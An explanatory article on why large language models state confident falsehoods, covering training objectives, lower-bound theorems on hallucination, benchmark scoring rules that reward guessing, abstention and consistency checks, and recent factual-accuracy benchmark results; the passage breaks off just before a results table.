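# Hallucination, weak self-monitoring, fixed knowledge and human checking in large language models: the evidence and the fixes

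## The four claims and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models power chatbots like ChatGPT, coding assistants, and AI agents that carry out longer jobs with little supervision. Critics and users often list four limitations: the models state falsehoods with confidence, judge their own reliability poorly, do not learn from use after release, and need people to check their work. Each claim is partly about how the models work and partly about how well they perform.

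### Predicting the next word

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The court held that the contract was", the tokens "void" and "enforceable" might get high probabilities and "purple" almost none. Software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes several hundred of these steps.

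The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the quantity that pretraining pushes up:

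L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context the model uses to predict it, and Θ stands for the weights. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the token that came next, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum. If it gave only 0.01, the token adds about −4.6, so very low probabilities reduce the sum much more. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that even error-free training text would not eliminate hallucination.

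During pretraining, the model makes every prediction from real text, even after a wrong guess, but in use it continues from its own output. An error can therefore affect later predictions. If the model makes up a name for a lawsuit, it then predicts the court and the year from text that includes that name.

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents well but follows requests poorly. Developers then apply post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several methods. Developers can train the model further on examples of good answers. They can also reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program can verify as correct. Post-training affects both the model's skill and its manner, including how readily it declines to answer a question.

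After release, the weights normally stay fixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the released model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. The model keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. All of these messages must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Text in the window can change the answer a great deal. For example, a few worked examples in a prompt will often get a model to do a task it would otherwise get wrong, without changing any weights. But the effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

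### The model and the system around it

Few people use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found that many of them did not clearly separate the two terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained weights and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for input and output. Under a recital in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

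A Chinese court has already used this distinction to assign blame. Sun and colleagues cite the case of AlienChat, a chat application whose developers the court convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had built around the model led it to produce the material.

The additions that matter most for the four limitations are search, tools, stored memory and reviewers. Search brings documents into the context window before the model answers. Tools let the model use other software, such as a calculator or a program interpreter. Memory means notes that the system saves and later puts back into the window. Reviewers are programs, other models or people that accept or reject the output. None of these changes the model's weights, but any of them can change what reaches the user. The claim that "language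 models make up sources" may therefore be true of a model answering closed-book, from its weights alone, but false of the product built on it.

### An invented precedent

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot that has no search tool for a precedent on an unusual point of tenancy law. The reply gives a case name, court, year and summary with no hint of doubt, but the case does not exist. The lawyer can't find it and says so, and the chatbot returns an apology. A week later, she asks for a draft of the whole brief in a new conversation, and the draft cites the same case. She misses it, but a clerk checking the citations before filing catches it.

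The invented case is a hallucination, which is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that its claimed source does not support. The claim that models "hallucinate" is too vague to test, since any model will make some mistakes. A testable version is that a model without the right answer will often present a wrong one as fact when it could have abstained, by declining to answer or saying that it did not know. A model would be a counterexample if it abstained on nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong and still answered most of the ones it could get right. The second condition excludes a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, which would never hallucinate but would be useless.

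A sign of uncertainty should have warned the lawyer, but there was none. The self-monitoring claim is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, and that the model makes poor use of whatever signal it does have. A model would count against this claim if its stated confidence matched how often it was right (calibration) and separated its good answers from its bad ones (discrimination), on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and if it then abstained or searched when its confidence was low.

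Psychologists call this pair of abilities metacognition. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, a medical review, traces the usual account to Nelson and Narens, who in 1990 divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps track of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, and control uses that information to change what the object level does. The lawyer's chatbot could have failed at either, and the two failures would need different fixes even though the reply would look the same. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked the invented case as less certain than a real one, or perhaps something did and the model answered anyway.

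Machine-learning papers use "metacognition" much more loosely than psychologists do. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition and report that the word often means only that a model reviews and revises its output. One group they cite uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A revised answer is weak evidence of monitoring in the psychologists' sense, because a model can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

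The same case came back a week later because the model's weights are fixed. The correction was in the context window of the first conversation, and the second conversation began without it. In testable form, the fixed-knowledge claim is that a user's correction does not change what the same model answers in a fresh conversation unless something outside the model has stored the correction and supplies it again. The way an ordinary released model is built makes this almost certain to be true. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen for individual users and rely on memory in the context.

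The claim that a model's knowledge is fixed after release has at least one exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains its Composer model on them, tests the result, and releases new weights as often as every five hours. Each round pools billions of tokens, and they report that the training signal is noisy enough to need large batches. The model therefore learns from many users' reactions together, but the method doesn't guarantee that one person's correction of one fact would survive. It is still worth testing whether a system can make particular corrections last without damaging the model's existing abilities.

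The fourth claim is that people must check the work. As an empirical claim, it means that on a given task, with the best automatic checks in place, more serious errors get through without a human reviewer than with one. A trial in which the reviewer made no difference would refute the claim for that task, and the answer may well vary from one task to the next. "Must" can also mean that the law or prudence requires checking, but neither requirement is a fact about models. The clerk caught the missing case, but the lawyer, who was also a human reviewer, had let the citation through. An automatic search of a case-law database would have caught the missing case as surely as the clerk did, but it would not have shown whether a genuine case supported the argument.

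### False, unfaithful or badly reasoned

The invented precedent is an error of fact because it conflicts with the world. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) puts made-up bibliographic records, a similar error in academic work, in the same category. An error of faithfulness is a conflict with the source document, whether or not the document is correct. The model makes this kind of error if the lawyer uploads a real judgment in which the landlord won and the summary says that the tenant did. If the judgment contains a wrong date and the summary silently corrects it, the summary is accurate about the world but unfaithful to its source.

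Reasoning can fail even when every fact and quotation is accurate. The model might cite a real case correctly, with the right dates, and then miscount the time the client has left to sue. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that write out a correct algorithm and then make mistakes carrying it out step by step. Running the same algorithm in an ordinary program interpreter avoids those mistakes. A search engine would not have helped, because the model was not missing any facts. The boundary between reasoning and faithfulness errors is not settled, though, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classifies contradictory reasoning under faithfulness.

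In early research on summarising and translating text, "hallucination" meant output unfaithful to the source. When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, the word also came to mean false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that competing definitions compare output against different sources of truth. Definitions also differ on whether the error must be confident or plausible. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it that way. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

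Kim and colleagues also propose a way to sort confident errors. They put each question in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, under several instructions and settings. If any version produces the right answer, the information was in the weights and the model failed to use it, which they call a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and suspect that the information is missing or inaccessible. About ten paraphrases are enough for the labels to stabilize. Failure on every paraphrase doesn't prove that the information is missing, because an untried wording might have worked. In the lawyer's case, the method would test whether a better question could have produced a genuine precedent or whether the model needed a database.

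### What a hallucination rate counts

Test designers disagree about what to divide by, and the choice can change the result completely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post with the same title as the paper, gives results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The same answers yield these figures:

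| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) | −4 | −51 |

The older model is slightly more accurate. OpenAI's "rate of hallucination" is the share of wrong answers among all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its rates, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of attempted answers that are wrong "selective risk". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so its rate describes what a model does when it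 lacks the answer and is a poor guide to how often a user will meet a falsehood. By this measure, a model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model with 20 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 50 abstentions has a lower rate of 38%, although it states three times as many falsehoods.

For longer answers, evaluators must also choose what to count as one error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that in one set of o3 answers, 12.7% of individual claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, reports the share of runs with at least one hallucination. It adds a second measure because that share counts a run with ten kinds of hallucination the same as a run with one kind. Grading also adds noise,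 because a strict comparison with an answer key can reject a valid answer that the key omits, as Terven and colleagues warn.

The tests also measure different things. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests recall without documents or tools, so its results describe a model alone, while OpenAI's figures for o3 come from a system with web browsing switched on. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark built on tasks from the legal software company Harvey. It does not report a separate hallucination rate for that benchmark, but it gives no credit to work that contains even one material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

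## Why training produces confident falsehoods

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why even error-free training text would not eliminate hallucination. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises OpenAI's 2025 preprint, and three of its four authors are current or former OpenAI employees. It describes two causes. First, pretraining on a finite amount of text leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones, so it writes both. Second, most tests used after pretraining give no credit for "I don't know", which favours models that guess. A theorem supports the first cause, while the second is an argument about incentives with thinner evidence.

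### Why writing is as hard as judging

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the proof uses the model to classify statements, labelling a statement valid if its probability is high and an error if it is low. If many of these labels are wrong, the model must also produce many errors when it generates text.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The judge's test is a mixture: half the items come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The judge calls an item valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 is then:

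err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the model's probability of producing a text that the judge would accept and the training distribution's probability of doing so.

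The factor of two comes from how the test weights its items. Each error has a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing on the test. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30% of the training distribution. The model must then assign a total probability within δ of 30% to texts the judge rejects. Valid texts can receive only a little of that, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

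Birthdays are a good way to check the theorem. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is on the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%. If the model has memorised the date instead, err_iiv is 0 and the bound is uninformative.

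A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem has to allow for it. If the training text always gives the date, the judge still fails half the test, but δ is now 1 because the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never contains. The right-hand side then falls below zero, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

A model with a large δ can avoid errors, but pretraining pushes δ down. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the pretraining loss as all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ were not zero, rescaling those probabilities would fit the training text better, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a small δ. They call this a weak form of calibration and compare it to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of rainy days. It differs from the calibration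 of stated confidence, because a model could state its confidence perfectly, abstain whenever its confidence was low, and still have a large δ.

According to OpenAI's preprint, this result applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, not only to models that write one word at a time. A particular architecture can still add errors of its own.

### Facts without a pattern

The theorem implies more errors when the difference between valid and invalid statements is harder to learn. A good model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns. But knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help it work out the next person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

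Kalai and colleagues model such facts as questions whose right answers are random and unrelated to each other. The training data are N examples, each pairing a question with its answer or with an abstention. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays m is 364. The article's example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The smaller terms make that "at least about 20%". With δ at zero and a billion examples, the bound is 18.9%. With only a million it is 7.7%, so the rule of thumb needs a very large training set.

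The share of facts that appear only once in the data estimates how much the data left out, and doesn't imply that models get those once-seen facts wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next example will be new is roughly the share of examples seen only once. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only sighting of their species, should expect about one in five of the next birds to be a new species. When the data contain no answer to a question, nothing the model has learned can depend on that answer, so on average the judge does no better than a coin toss. Theorem 1 then doubles that error.

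The supplement to the *Nature* article shows that the bound is close to the best possible by describing an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data, including those seen once. On all other questions, the algorithm abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%. The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A well-fitted model abstains about as often as the text does, and not specifically when it doesn't know the answer.

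The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not people. If eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two little-known people, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The error rate, likewise, applies when users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text. A user who asks only about obscure people will see a higher error rate.

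Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Publications appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues respond that the bound is only a minimum error rate and that a poor model adds further errors. They write that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. So the lawyer's chatbot may have invented a precedent because its training text contained no suitable case, or because it contained one that the weights did not retain.

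Another theorem covers errors from poor models. For multiple-choice questions with C options and no abstention, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the judge's error rate at the best setting the model family allows. The article's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model sees only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The judge is wrong half the time, so with two options the model must be wrong at least half the time. Fixing this takes a better model rather than more data. In a modern example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word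 out and found one.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on the birthdays it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

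In a review of ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an answer that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA set of short factual questions, has a separate grade for questions not attempted and describes the ideal model as one that skips questions when it isn't confident. But developers often quote only the share of right answers, so even SimpleQA has ended up as an accuracy test.

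The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors, as the American SAT once did and some Indian entrance exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p > L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. Under plain accuracy, L is 0, so t is 0 and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Under the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, L is 1, so t is 1/2.

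| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if more likely right than (t) | Expected score, 30% likely to be right | Expected score, 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Under plain accuracy scoring, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average falls to 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8. A 3-point penalty corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold (the 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2). Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold, creates the same incentives without negative marks. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

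Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. The *Nature* article proposes stating the scoring rule in the question itself, as an "open rubric", and doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more specialist hallucination tests. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up capacity limit for a lift could do far more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If the rule is hidden, cautious and bold models may both lose points because their approach doesn't match it. Stating the rule lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

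In a run of SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini again trailed o4-mini on accuracy, 16.0% to 20.6%, because it abstained on 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. But GPT-5-mini's wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% of the questions to 76.7%.

### An experiment with four models

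Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring affects which fixes look worthwhile. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. The check has the model answer each question twice, independently, and then judge whether the two answers agree. The system gives the user the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

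The check had these effects when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The article gives accuracy and net score, and subtracting net score from accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
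| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the check would lower all four models' scores on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Even with the check, the models still answered between 9% and 20% of all questions wrongly, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

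The authors next put the rule in the prompt, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9. At zero penalty there is no point in abstaining, so they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. Accuracy then rose by 1 or 2 points in every model instead of falling. At a penalty of 1, the net scores were:

| Model | No rule, no check | Rule stated | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
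| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, so the models can adjust somewhat. But comparing two answers helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 much more than knowing the penalty did.

The models also adjusted far too little. In all cases but one, a model abstained more often when the threshold was higher. But without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt had set 75% as the break-even point for answering. At a penalty of 9, the corresponding figure is 90%.

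This is good evidence that the scoring rule determines whether a fix looks like an improvement. It is weaker evidence that scoring rules made the models guess, because the experiment involved no training and used only one set of short questions. OpenAI concedes in a web post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The causal claim, that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The authors also acknowledge a practical weakness of open rubrics, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be.

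### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists make the much stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that a function f gives the one correct output for every possible input, and they count a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on even one input.

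Their proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all the inputs the same way. They then construct f so that the correct answer to input 0 differs from model 0's output, the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. To get infinitely many errors, they make the correct answer to each input differ from the outputs of all the models up to and including that number. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on input 3 and on every input after it. The argument works for any architecture and any training data.

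The mathematics is sound, but the proof constructs f, the function that defines the correct answers, by picking answers that certain models did not give. Real facts don't depend on model outputs in this way, and Paris is the capital of France whatever any model says. The theorem shows that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers on which they all make errors. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about are such a set. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they also describe tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time. For those tasks, the limit is more than a technicality. But their definition of hallucination also treats abstaining with "I don't know" as an error wherever f gives a different answer.

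Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of this result that holds even when an input has several acceptable outputs. They show that there is one fixed set of acceptable answers for which every model answers wrongly on infinitely many inputs. "I don't know" must be unacceptable for infinitely many inputs, because otherwise a program that always abstained would be a counterexample.

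In the same paper, Suzuki and colleagues explain that this matters little in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For instance, there are infinitely many questions more than a million characters long, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault. This fits well with the singleton bound, which concerns the errors that remain when the data are finite. But the guarantee depends on having enough data, so it is little help with a fact that was published only once or never.

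Other proofs start from the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility theorem, says one earlier proof of this kind is really about the impossibility of exhaustive, real-time fact-checking. Definitions also cause problems. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The *Nature* article avoids this problem by separating valid texts from errors at the start.

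People have drawn practical lessons from these theorems that don't follow. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the proof by Xu and colleagues to show that models need outside help, such as retrieval or human intervention. But a model joined to a search program and a fixed database is still a computable function, so the proof applies to it too and isn't a reason to use retrieval, though there are other good reasons.

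The most direct reply to every claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a system can abstain. OpenAI's preprint describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator can't answer. It escapes Theorem 1 because its δ is large, which is why the preprint calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

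Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that abstention has a limit. Take a formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, such as ordinary arithmetic. Some statements are provable in it, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program that always gives a reply can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side, and would eventually find whichever exists. If neither exists, it would search forever, and any general rule for when to stop would also make it give up on some provable statements. A program that always replies must therefore either abstain on some questions that have answers or get some wrong. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only.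 Imamura notes that the theorem is about worst cases and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

So hallucination is avoidable in principle, and the dispute is over how much a model must give up to avoid it. The database program gives up nearly everything. The consistency check lowered the share of right answers by between 3 and 13 points and still left some errors. OpenAI's preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid output. A model that recognises its own limits well would give up less. OpenAI argues that this doesn't require a large model. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to work out whether it is enough to answer.

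### What the theory leaves out

The most obvious omission from the theorems is false training text, which they assume does not exist. OpenAI's preprint lists "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of error but does not treat it formally. The researchers expect real error rates to be higher as a result. Unlike a birthday mentioned only once, a popular misconception appears many times in the training text, so it adds nothing to the singleton rate, and repetition teaches the model the error more firmly. Post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories.

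The theorems also assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. The preprint calls this assumption unrealistic and gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Training text may contain few questions phrased that way, and some models get it wrong. The theorems don't distinguish between small and large errors either, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. They also don't account for hedged answers such as "probably in the autumn".

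The largest gap in the argument concerns post-training. The lower bounds apply to a model that fits its training text closely, and reinforcement learning can move a model away from that fit. No theorem in the article gives a minimum error rate for a released chatbot. The only result for that stage is that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. But human raters shape a model as well as benchmark scores, and they may reward the wrong things. Imamura cites studies in which people sometimes preferred agreeable or well-written answers to true ones, and experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If raters reward such answers, changing the benchmarks would leave part of the incentive to bluff in place.

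## How often current models state falsehoods, and what scaling changes

Only tests can show how often a released chatbot states falsehoods. Published rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of that spread arises because testers ask different questions and divide the number of falsehoods by different totals.

### A closed-book test in six domains

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of short, closed-book questions. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

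A software agent writes the questions from authoritative publications, then revises or drops the ambiguous ones. *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the test, gives an example close to the lawyer's problem. The agent first asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, a question with many right answers, then revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough, so the scores show how models perform on difficult questions rather than typical ones.

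A separate model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Artificial Analysis turns the grades into accuracy, net score and its hallucination rate (wrong answers out of all responses that were not correct). Two of these combine in a useful way:

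wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

How often a model states falsehoods depends on how often it fails to produce the right answer and, when it fails, how often it gives a wrong answer rather than none. A developer can reduce falsehoods by lowering either rate.

The prompt in the original test instructed models to answer only if they were confident and included a statement that abstaining was better than being wrong. Wrong answers on this test are therefore more informative than those on tests with no penalty for guessing, although the prompt didn't specify how much worse an error was than abstaining.

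In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or mistaken. The set now has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

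### The most knowledgeable model and the most cautious one

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1. Artificial Analysis reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. The difference, 12%, is the share of wrong answers. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partly correct answers. Of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, Fable 5.2 therefore answered about 57% wrongly. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

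Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%. When Carbon doesn't have the right answer, it nearly always abstains or gives a partly correct one. But Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores, and the third is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than that. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. It gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, probably because it has less knowledge, but it is much better at holding back when it doesn't have the right answer.

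Which of them a user should prefer depends on what an error costs. Suppose a model with Carbon's 4% rate gets half the questions right. It then gets 2% wrong. With the penalties from the earlier discussion of scoring rules, the two sets of answers would earn:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Fable 5.2 (79% right, 12% wrong) | Cautious model (50% right, 2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
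| 9 | −29 | 32 |

A student looking for ideas would probably choose Fable 5.2. The lawyer might do better with the cautious model because a single invented precedent could get her in trouble with a judge, even though she would have to look up far more herself. The prompts in this comparison did not state the penalty for a wrong answer, and either model might behave differently if they did.

Fable 5.2's readiness to answer also helped its net score on the test. Answering raises that score if more than 50% of the answers are right, and about 87% of Fable 5.2's were, leaving aside partly correct ones. The model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 57% and still judge fairly well when to answer, if most of its errors were on questions it had good reason to expect to get right.

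### Ten months of results

Scores on the original question set go back further. In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 by about April 2026, and by about September GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

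The published scores for six of these models are enough to work out how each one's responses divided up:

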